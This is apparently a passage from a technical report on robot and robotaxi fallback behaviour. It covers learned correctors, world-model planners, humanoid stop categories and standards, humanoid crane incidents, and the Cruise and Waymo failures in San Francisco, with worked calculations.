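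The corrector helped clearly on only one task, in which the arm hits a block with a hammer. The policy alone completed 54 per cent of those runs. For every 100 runs, the second run of each scene changed the outcome as follows:

| Second run | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Learned corrector | 29.2 | 15.7 | +13.5 |

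About two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened without the corrector, so a study that counted only rescued failures would have greatly overstated the corrector's effect.

The scripted retreat did slightly better than the corrector. It raised success by 14.9 percentage points with the same alarm, and by 15.3 points when it started at a fixed time. The corrector raised it by 13.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.4 to 17.7. Each result comes from 972 pairs of runs. The differences between the fallbacks are well within the uncertainty, and a second round of tests found no clear difference either. Sheng and colleagues had decided in advance to call two methods equivalent only if the 90 per cent interval for their difference lay within 5 points either way. Only some of their comparisons of the corrector with the retreat met this standard. The evidence therefore shows no advantage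 for the corrector, but it does not prove that the two are equally good. The corrector showed no advantage even though Sheng and colleagues had tuned it on other scenes and had not tuned the retreat.

Moving back seems to matter, because pausing the arm or giving it a fixed action changed success by less than 2 points. But a retreat moves only the arm and cannot pick up an object that has fallen over, which may be why it does not help in general. On the other three tasks, the retreat's effects were −0.9, −5.6 and +1.5 points, and the corrector's were +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8, none distinguishable from zero. On the task where its effect was −5.6 points, the retreat spoiled a larger share of the successful runs than a plain repeat did, by 12.6 percentage points, though the interval is wide (0.8 to 24.2). On a physical robot, backing up at the wrong moment could also cause a collision.

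Whether a fallback pays off depends on how good the policy already is. If the policy succeeds in a fraction b of runs, the fallback improves the total only if

rescue rate / spoil rate > b / (1 − b)

where the rescue rate is the share of failures it turns into successes and the spoil rate is the share of successes it turns into failures. At 54 per cent success, the ratio must exceed 1.2. At 90 per cent it must exceed 9, so a fallback that rescues 60 per cent of failures must spoil fewer than 7 per cent of successes.

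### Planning a correction with a world model

A planner that uses a learned model, like those in the first sections, can also supply a correction. When the monitor of Crosby and colleagues raises an alarm, their program takes the policy's next actions as a starting point. The cross-entropy method then uses a world model to search for better actions close to these, scoring them by the monitor's estimate of progress. The robot executes the first few actions of the best candidate and returns control to the policy. On the physical arm, one search took 108 ms.

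In 3,000 paired simulated runs over ten tasks, the planner raised success from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. It turned 369 failures into successes (45 per cent of the failures) and 102 successes into failures (5 per cent of the successes). The largest gain, 27 percentage points, came when the policy tended to open the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, success rose from 40 per cent of 120 runs to 60 per cent of 50. These were separate sets of runs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 36 percentage points.

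Using a learned model for the fallback brings back model exploitation. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the model predicted that grasps of the thin bottle would succeed when they did not, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. The planner rescued 9 runs of this task and spoiled 12. Because the same estimate of progress triggers the alarm and scores the candidate corrections, one error in it can both interrupt a good run and make a bad correction look promising.

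Crosby and colleagues reduce exploitation by sampling only variations that resemble the movements in their recordings. Replacing these with generic smooth variations lowered average success on four tasks by 4.7 points. They acknowledge that the restriction does not eliminate exploitation.

A correction that helps a weak policy can harm a better one. On a task of opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, the planner raised the original policy's success rate from 57 to 67 per cent. Crosby and colleagues then retrained the policy on its own successful runs, which brought it to 75.3 per cent without the planner. Adding the planner to the retrained policy lowered its success rate to 66 per cent. The monitor caught about the same share of failures for both versions, so the corrections caused the drop. Crosby and colleagues did not compare the planner with a scripted retreat, so it is not known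 how much of the planner's gain required a world model.

### Withdrawing a predicted camera view

A robot can also keep following its policy but stop using a prediction that has become unreliable. In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed MINT, a system that does this when cameras stop working during a task. They first trained policies on recordings with some camera views missing. When a view is lost, MINT can temporarily replace it with a predicted one.

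If the cameras on the robot's base fail, MINT uses a world model to predict their views from the robot's actions. The model also predicts the view from the wrist camera, which still works, so MINT can compare that prediction with a real image. MINT withdraws the predicted views if the two wrist images differ too much, if the predicted scene changes implausibly fast or barely changes while the robot moves, or if the model's inputs look unfamiliar. Even if none of this happens, it withdraws them after 64 steps (3.2 seconds). The policy then continues without those views, and MINT does not restore the predictions during that run. Leaving them off is sensible because the model builds each prediction on earlier ones, and a later match at the wrist would not prove that the other views are right again. The wrist comparison is only an indirect check, since the wrist camera may not see an object that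 the model has misplaced.

The predictions contributed much less than the training. Jiang and colleagues tested policies on 900 simulated kitchen scenes. Their score combined success with all cameras working and the share of successes that remained under various camera failures. For GR00T N1.5, a policy from Nvidia, the score rose from 0.246 to 0.438 with the training alone and to 0.462 with predicted views added. They did not test MINT with its reliability checks switched off, so the benefit of withdrawing bad predictions is unknown. In tests on a physical AgiBot G2 robot, with ten trials per task and condition, MINT did better than the original policy whenever a camera was missing.

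When all cameras failed 30 per cent of the way through a task, GR00T N1.5 with MINT still completed about 15 per cent of the tasks it could do with working cameras. This score measures only task completion and leaves out any damage the robot does. If a robot without working cameras would fail the other 85 per cent of tasks, it would probably do better to stop.

### When a person can take over

A person can help only if the robot can wait safely. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, an arm that keeps moving at 20 cm/s will travel 2 m before the operator acts, so the robot has to stop before handing over control. An arm holding an empty cup can usually wait, but one holding a pan over a hot stove may not be able to. In the hammer task, a short pause of 40 steps had no detectable effect on success.

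The operator's time is also limited. At FIPER's average rates, a policy that fails in 10 of 100 runs would call for help about 41 times, and most of those calls would be false alarms. Römer and colleagues note that early warnings may justify many false alarms in surgery. In a warehouse, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous, having a person check every alarm could cost too much. If each robot has its own operator, someone can answer every call, but a few people serving a whole fleet may not be able to.

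A robot could try an automatic fallback first and call a person only if that fails. On the lunchbox task, 34 of the 50 runs triggered an alarm, and 14 of these succeeded after the fallback planner intervened. Calling a person only after the planner failed would have cut the calls from 34 to 20. But repeated failed attempts may make the scene harder for the operator to repair, so the robot should limit the number of attempts.

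People can often repair such scenes by remote control. To create training data, four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 of the failure situations in *LIBERO-Recover*. They sometimes moved the gripper to a more convenient position before touching any object, much like a scripted retreat. These recordings come from a simulator and do not measure how quickly an operator could respond to an unexpected call for help.

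A simpler option is for someone next to the robot to put the objects back and restart the task. Sheng and colleagues calculate that restarting every failed hammer run from a reset scene would raise success by about 20 percentage points, at least as much as the retreat or the corrector achieved. This works only if the failure breaks nothing and can be detected reliably. The robot stays stopped until someone comes, so its stopped state must remain safe however long that takes.

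## Stopping a humanoid robot that falls when its power is cut

A standing humanoid robot balances by constantly making small corrections with its motors, so it falls if someone switches them off. A robot arm that has stopped to wait for help can usually hold its position for hours, because brakes lock its joints even without power. Agility Robotics has had to address this problem for Digit, a two-legged robot that carries bins and baskets in factories and warehouses. The latest model, Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, moves out of the way, stands still or sits down when it detects a person nearby.

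### Why standing still takes power

In a simple model of balance, all of the robot's mass sits at one point, at a height h above the floor. The feet push against the floor at a point p, which the controller can shift by pressing harder with the toes or the heels. If the mass is at the horizontal position x, its acceleration is

a = (g/h) · (x − p)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The acceleration points away from p, so a small lean keeps growing. For a mass 0.9 m above the floor, an offset of 1 cm grows to 2.7 cm in half a second and 13.6 cm in a second if the controller does nothing. To reverse the lean, the controller has to move p beyond the mass. It can do this only within the area between and under the feet, so if the mass has gone too far, the robot must take a step.

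A walking robot also has to step in the right place to stop. In the same model, the foot must land ahead of the mass by v · √(h/g), where v is the walking speed. At 1 m/s, that is 30 cm. If the foot lands only 20 cm ahead, the robot tips forward over it and needs another step, while at 40 cm it tips backward. The length of a real foot allows a few centimetres of error, but the robot still has to compute the step and have enough power to make it.

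### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

The right category depends on what the machine does without power:

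| Machine | Suitable stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Category 0 or 1 | Brakes hold the joints without power, and category 1 is gentler at high speed |
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | Category 1 | The motors slow it under control, and it then stands without power |
| Gripper holding a load | Category 2 for the grip, even if the arm loses power | Many grippers drop the load without power |
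| Standing biped | Category 1 ending in a seated or supported posture, or category 2 for a pause | It falls without power |

A designer can avoid the gripper's problem with a spring that keeps the fingers closed. A biped has no equally simple solution, since brakes on its joints would stop the knees from folding, but the whole robot could still topple.

ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. A protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when someone comes close, may also be category 2, which leaves the power on, provided that the controller checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves. This works well for a fixed arm, but a standing biped always moves slightly to keep its balance. Cutting its power in response to an unexpected movement could make it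 fall on someone nearby.

### How Digit learned to stop without falling

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with the controller failed.

They later put the safety controller inside the robot. It is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated industrial computer that works separately from Digit's main control system and can intervene if that system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. A stop now works as follows:

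1. Someone presses the emergency stop, the robot loses communication, or the PLC intervenes.
2. A safety protocol carries the stop signal over the robot's internal network.
3. The motors keep their power while Digit comes to rest. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* specifies that this lasts until the robot can stop without falling over.
4. The power goes off.

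The third step is the hardest, because a PLC that can cut the power can't necessarily balance a robot. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the software that coordinates Digit's body as a learned model trained in simulation. If the same model also performs the stop, a fault in the model could make a stop necessary and also make that stop fail. A separate, simpler balance controller would avoid this, much as the trusted controller does in the Simplex architecture. The company's account does not identify the software that performs the stop, and it gives no stopping time, stopping distance or final posture.

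If the balance software fails completely, the robot will probably fall whatever the PLC does. Agility Robotics acknowledges that the PLC and the controlled stop could not guarantee the safety of people nearby. It therefore kept every Digit it had deployed behind physical barriers whenever the robot's movement or balance posed a risk.

### What performance level d covers

The PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of a machine's control system, defines these levels from a to e by how often a safety function fails in a way that leaves it unable to stop the robot. Level d, the second best, means an average of one such failure every 1 million to 10 million hours.

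Such a failure is rare for a single robot but less so for a fleet. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility wants its new Digit to work more than 20 hours a day. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would run for a total of 3.65 million hours a year. At the weaker end of level d, each safety function would fail dangerously three or four times a year somewhere in the fleet. Such a failure hurts someone only if the robot needs the function before anyone has found the fault.

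Operating experience is far too short to confirm such a rate. Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no safety function had failed in that time, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident only that failures occur less than once in about 22,000 hours. Confirming a rate of one failure in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Engineers therefore work out the performance level from the design, including component reliability, duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests.

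The PLC's performance level also doesn't measure how often Digit stays upright during a stop, which depends on the balance software, the floor and the load in the robot's hands.

### Digit 5 outside the barrier

Agility designed Digit 5 for what it calls cooperative safety, which means that the robot and people can share a space without a barrier but do not handle the same object at the same time. In Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained that this is harder for a humanoid than for a wheeled warehouse robot because the wheeled robot can stay safe by keeping its distance from everything, while a humanoid has to touch things to do its job. Wise also said that no cooperatively safe humanoid existed yet. Agility's chief executive later claimed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved the problem for its next robot.

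Digit 5 looks for people using several kinds of sensor and AI software running on an onboard Nvidia computer, and it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Learned software therefore helps decide when to stop, although the separate PLC was meant to protect people from faults in the robot's other software. Even a reliable PLC can't stop the robot for a person the detector missed. If a detector missed one person in 10,000 and the robot met 100 people an hour, the detector would miss someone every 100 hours on average, 10,000 times as often as the weaker limit of level d allows.

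These rates are invented, and most misses would be harmless, but they show why the detector needs its own evidence. Agility Robotics itself argues that developers of AI safety functions should measure how often the models fail, find the causes and keep checking performance after deployment, but its account contains no such measurements for Digit 5. The company's chairman told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data", but his statement did not supply the data (Shelton, 2026).

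The public evidence so far is mainly demonstrations and the company's own descriptions. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops down when a person comes around a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it succeeds. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, notes that an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection, but that robot was not designed to work without a barrier. The 65,000 hours are also weak evidence for Digit 5, because previous models had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal adds that legged robots are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

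### How far away the person must be

A planner's braking check, described earlier, compares the robot's stopping distance with the free space ahead. If a person is approaching, the robot must also allow for the distance the person covers before it has stopped. Leaving out allowances for outstretched arms and sensor error, the separation it needs is

S = u · (t + b) + v · t + d

where u is the person's speed, v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time, b is the braking time and d is the braking distance. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s.

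The wheeled robot in the earlier braking example, moving at 1 m/s, needs 0.45 m to stop. That takes 0.7 s, including a reaction time of 0.2 s, and the person walks another 1.12 m in the meantime. A biped may have to slow down over several steps. If it takes 1 s to stop after the same reaction time, and another 2 s to sit down, the distances are as follows:

| Robot and final state | Robot travels | Person travels | Separation needed |
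|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, stopped | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| Biped, standing still | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| Biped, seated | 0.70 m | 5.12 m | 5.82 m |

The speeds and times are examples, not measurements of Digit. A seated robot is much less likely to fall, but sitting down may take too long when a person is already close. In this example, a person 4 m away could reach the robot before it had finished sitting. Standing still is quicker, but the robot could still fall. If it is 1.75 m tall and might topple towards the person, the separation needed for standing still rises from 2.62 to 4.37 m.

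Corners make this harder, because the robot can't respond to a person its sensors can't see. If people can appear 2 m away, the biped in the table must walk at no more than 0.77 m/s to stop in time. External sensors could give it more warning. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a safety company, on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. FORT also supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, but the supervisor's reaction time then becomes part of t. An extra second would increase the separation for standing still by 2.6 m.

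### A standard for robots that balance

Existing safety standards do not fully cover robots like Digit. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes in the proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of an industrial robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover factories.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged and four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover its integration into a workplace. Integration matters because the distance a robot needs to stop safely also depends on the floor, the corners and the people at the site.

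*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says that work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years. By mid-2026, the committee was consulting its members on a draft. The draft still needed wider comment and voting, then final approval, so publication before 2028 is unlikely. According to DIN, Germany's standards body, a project to adopt the document as a European standard began in January 2026.

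The working group wants to specify how safe a robot must be and let manufacturers choose the method, so the final standard may not settle whether a robot should stand still or sit down when someone approaches. China is considering its own mandatory standards. In December 2026, its industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for nine, including standards for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*).

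### A humanoid that lost contact with the ground

A robot hanging in the air needs a different stop from one that is standing. In 2025, Cix Liv, who was developing remotely piloted fighting robots, posted a video of a Unitree H1, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall, thrashing violently while it hung from a crane. Dynamic Business reports that the robot knocked boxes across the room and that the crane came down.

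Liv blamed the operators for running a "full body policy" while the robot's feet were off the ground, according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. Dynamic Business suggests that this set off a feedback loop in the balance system. That is plausible, but no published analysis of the robot's data confirms it. Pushing down with a foot normally shifts the body. Without a floor to push against, the policy's corrections don't have their usual effect, and further corrections may only add to the movement.

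If Liv's explanation is right, a check for ground contact would probably have prevented the accident. The H1 weighs 47 kg, so its feet together carry about 460 N when it stands and nothing when it hangs. A program could block the balance policy from starting until the feet carried, say, 400 N. The *H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a distributor, includes a start-up procedure in which the robot hangs from a gantry, so hanging is not unusual for this robot.

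The check is harder to use once the robot is moving, because a normal hop also takes both feet off the floor, for about 0.2 s if it raises the body by 5 cm. The program interrupts the hop if it reacts immediately, but if it waits half a second, the robot's arms can hit someone before it reacts.

The program also has to choose the right response. A robot on a secure support can't fall, so a category 0 stop is best. But if a standing robot's foot sensors fail and read zero, the same stop makes it fall. A second measurement, such as the weight on the hoist, would help to tell the two situations apart. The program could then cut the power only when the feet carried no weight and the hoist carried all of it.

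Another H1 video, from May 2025, shows why Liv's explanation should not be applied to every such incident. The robot was hanging from a crane in a factory when it started flailing at two men nearby (Ngo, 2025, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*). It stopped moving once a worker had pulled the crane back and the robot hung in the air (Boing Boing, 2025), which is the opposite of what Liv's explanation would predict. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* raises the possibility that a tether attached to the head disturbed the robot's balance. If the robot's feet were carrying part of its weight, a simple contact check might have let the policy continue.

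### An exit state for each phase of a task

The right way to stop can also change several times during an ordinary job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers define approved exit states for autonomous robots, because interrupting a physical action partway through can create a new risk. For a biped that moves bins, such a plan might look like this:

| Phase of the task | Approved exit |
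|---|---|
| Walking with empty hands | Stop walking, sit down, cut the power |
| Pulling a bin off a shelf | Push the bin back, let go, step away, sit down |
| Carrying a bin | Stop walking, lower the bin to the floor, sit down |
| Hanging from a gantry for maintenance | Cut the power at once |

Each exit needs its own conditions. The robot should not lower a bin to the floor if someone's foot is there, and it needs free space behind it to step away from a shelf. If a condition isn't met, the plan needs a second option, such as standing still and calling for help.

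Gill-Lakhowal is particularly concerned with robots that lose their authorization to continue, which is different from a fault or a hazard. For example, a supervisor might cancel a job while the robot is halfway through lifting a bin. Finishing the lift could be safe, but the robot no longer has permission to do it. Someone therefore has to approve in advance how the robot exits the job, including any movement it may still make after the cancellation. Factories may already have suitable rules, such as those in PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, but engineers need to check that they cover every phase.

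The proposed test withdraws authorization at random moments and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. But random timing can easily miss short phases. If a bin is half off the shelf for one second of a one-minute cycle, engineers need 179 trials for a 95 per cent chance of interrupting that phase at least once. Deliberately interrupting each phase several times would take far fewer trials, and could include moments when the robot has one foot in the air.

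## Robotaxis whose safe stop became a hazard

A driverless car, unlike a humanoid, stays upright when its power is cut. But it usually stops on a public road, where buses, pedestrians and fire engines need the space. Between 2023 and 2026, robotaxis in San Francisco caused trouble while carrying out fallbacks meant to reduce risk. A car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved when it should have stayed still. Cars run by Waymo, which began as a Google project, stopped in large numbers and blocked the streets. The public accounts of these incidents do not show a planning loop that diverged, so the incidents are evidence only about fallbacks.

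### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state that a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering society SAE International. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, this condition need not be the least risky option available. The car has to reach a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk of a stopped car depends mostly on where it stands, whereas the stop categories for industrial machines specify what happens to the power.

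California requires slightly more. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that applies to run driverless cars must describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system. The description must include moving the car a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". A car that stops in its lane because it can't find a way out may still comply.

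The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years for a minimum standard in the SAE definition. Under SAE's scheme, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

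### A pullover with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian crossed in front of both cars against the signal, cleared the Cruise car's lane and was then stuck in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. Cruise later commissioned investigations by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined their findings into a single timeline, in seconds before and after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

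| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
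| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging the pedestrian | up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | The software responds to wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop | – |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final rest | 0 |

The car kept accelerating towards the crosswalk because a learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking at −0.78 seconds.

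Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal safety regulator, describes how the fallback was supposed to work. A collision detection program classified each crash by who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. On 2 October, the program classified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car, which had already stopped once, moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m), causing serious injuries.

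Several errors contributed to that decision. The car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view close to the bumper, so the software had poor information about the pedestrian's position. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and it moved the car as if nobody had been there. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, because of a location error, the car pulled over needlessly when it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The pedestrian's legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them.

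Remote staff could not have prevented the movement, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and pulling over. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move after a probable collision with a pedestrian.

The car ended its pullover when the software detected a mismatch between the commanded and actual motion. A front wheel was spinning because the trapped pedestrian was holding the car back, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's ability to move. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The check stopped the car without identifying the cause, but only after the car had dragged the pedestrian for several seconds.

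Pulling over after a crash requires stronger evidence than staying put. With invented numbers, suppose a car left in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second serious crash, pulling over removes that risk, and dragging a person is about as harmful as the second crash. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. Software that has just lost sight of a pedestrian a few feet away can't justify that much confidence that nobody is under the car.

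The recall covered 950 driverless systems. Cruise updated the collision detection program and said that a car with the new version would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not describe in the filing how the new version recognises such a collision. The faulty version had been in use for two years. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet covering that distance would have about 0.6 to 6 such collisions.

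The update went first to Cruise's test cars, which had human supervisors. The DMV had suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because the DMV believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, so the revised fallback was never used in driverless service there.

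### Thousands of dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

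According to the California State Assembly's background paper, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

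### How the queue for remote help grows

In the fallback sequence for household robots, the robot calls a human only after it has tried stopping, reversing and replanning. A robotaxi at an unlit traffic light may stop and call a human in a single step, and it then stays stopped until someone answers.

The following numbers are invented. A fleet has 1,000 cars and 30 remote assistants. Each request takes an assistant 3 minutes, so together they can answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary day, cars send 5 requests a minute and hardly ever wait. Then a power cut raises the rate to 30 requests a minute for ten minutes, after which it returns to 5. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute during the surge and shrinks by only 5 a minute afterwards.

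If the streets are jammed and each request takes 5 minutes instead of 3, the assistants can answer only 6 requests a minute.

| Minutes since the power cut | Cars waiting, 3 minutes per request | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting, 5 minutes per request | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 min | 0 | 0 min |
| 5 | 100 | 10 min | 120 | 20 min |
| 10 | 200 | 20 min | 240 | 40 min |
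| 30 | 100 | 10 min | 220 | 37 min |
| 50 | 0 | 0 min | 200 | 33 min |
| 250 | 0 | 0 min | 0 | 0 min |

A ten-minute surge takes 50 minutes to clear in the first case and more than four hours in the second, because the longer requests leave almost no spare capacity to reduce the queue. Waiting cars also block the road, which makes other requests harder to resolve and adds to the delays.

Reducing the number of requests can therefore help more than hiring more assistants. In this example, if better information about the outage cut the surge from 30 requests a minute to 10, no queue would form, provided each request still took 3 minutes. Keeping up with 30 a minute would take 90 assistants, most of them idle on ordinary days. Waymo's update aims to reduce requests, but it deals only with power cuts, and the next two stoppages had other causes.

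Smith suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen delays more than a shortage of staff would. If assistants answered requests in order of arrival, one car might keep blocking ten others while an assistant helped a car in an empty street. Smith also raises the possibilities that the power cut disrupted the wireless link or that the cars rejected everything the assistants proposed. A larger staff wouldn't solve either problem. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the explanation that demand for help caused the delays.

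### Fireworks and floodwater

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a park in northern San Francisco, as crowds left a fireworks show. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. A car that stops to wait for outside help therefore has limited time, because once its battery runs out it cannot drive away even when help comes.

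Many people in the area also lost phone service. It is unclear how much this affected the cars, but Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get the help it needs. He also said Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time.

Waymo attributed the disruption to "extreme traffic congestion" and said it would learn from the event. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that after Lurie complained to the state's transport secretary, Waymo pointed to its record at the Super Bowl and World Cup matches and promised to keep working with the city. Waymo did not mention a technical change in either statement.

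The flooding of 18 November 2026 was a harder case for the software, because driving on could have been dangerous. At about 10:20 that morning, water was coming out of manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water in one of the few passable lanes, and traffic backed up behind it. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger who had spent an hour and a half crossing the city. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and the passenger could no longer reach customer support.

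Waymo suspended its service at about 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet probably meant fewer stranded cars, but it didn't prevent the jams.

Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Lurie welcomed the decision. The pause kept robotaxis from blocking flooded streets, but it required shutting down the entire local service, and Waymo can't pause ahead of a power cut that nobody has forecast.

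### Why a fleet needs its own safety check

A company that tests cars one at a time can easily miss this danger. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars stops in traffic for ten minutes once every 200 hours. If the stops are independent, an average of fewer than one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is about 1 in 50 million. But the stops are not independent in a power cut. The cars run the same software, meet the same unfamiliar signals and depend on the same remote staff, so hundreds can stop for the same reason within minutes.

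The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On a street with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane free for the traffic behind it. A second car stopped beside it blocks that side of the street. Cars further back may then be unable to pull over or turn round, even if their software selects the right manoeuvre.

Images from the December power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately. A fleet controller could look for a parking place before a car enters a congested street, or hold cars outside an area when requests for help start to exceed capacity. Both measures would have to start while the cars can still move.

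Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads together. A power cut or a large crowd can cause all three.

### The case for stopping and its cost to the city

Waymo attributes its confirmation requests to an "abundance of caution". A wrong decision at a dark junction can injure someone in a second, while waiting usually causes only a delay. The Cruise crash supports the case for waiting, since the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

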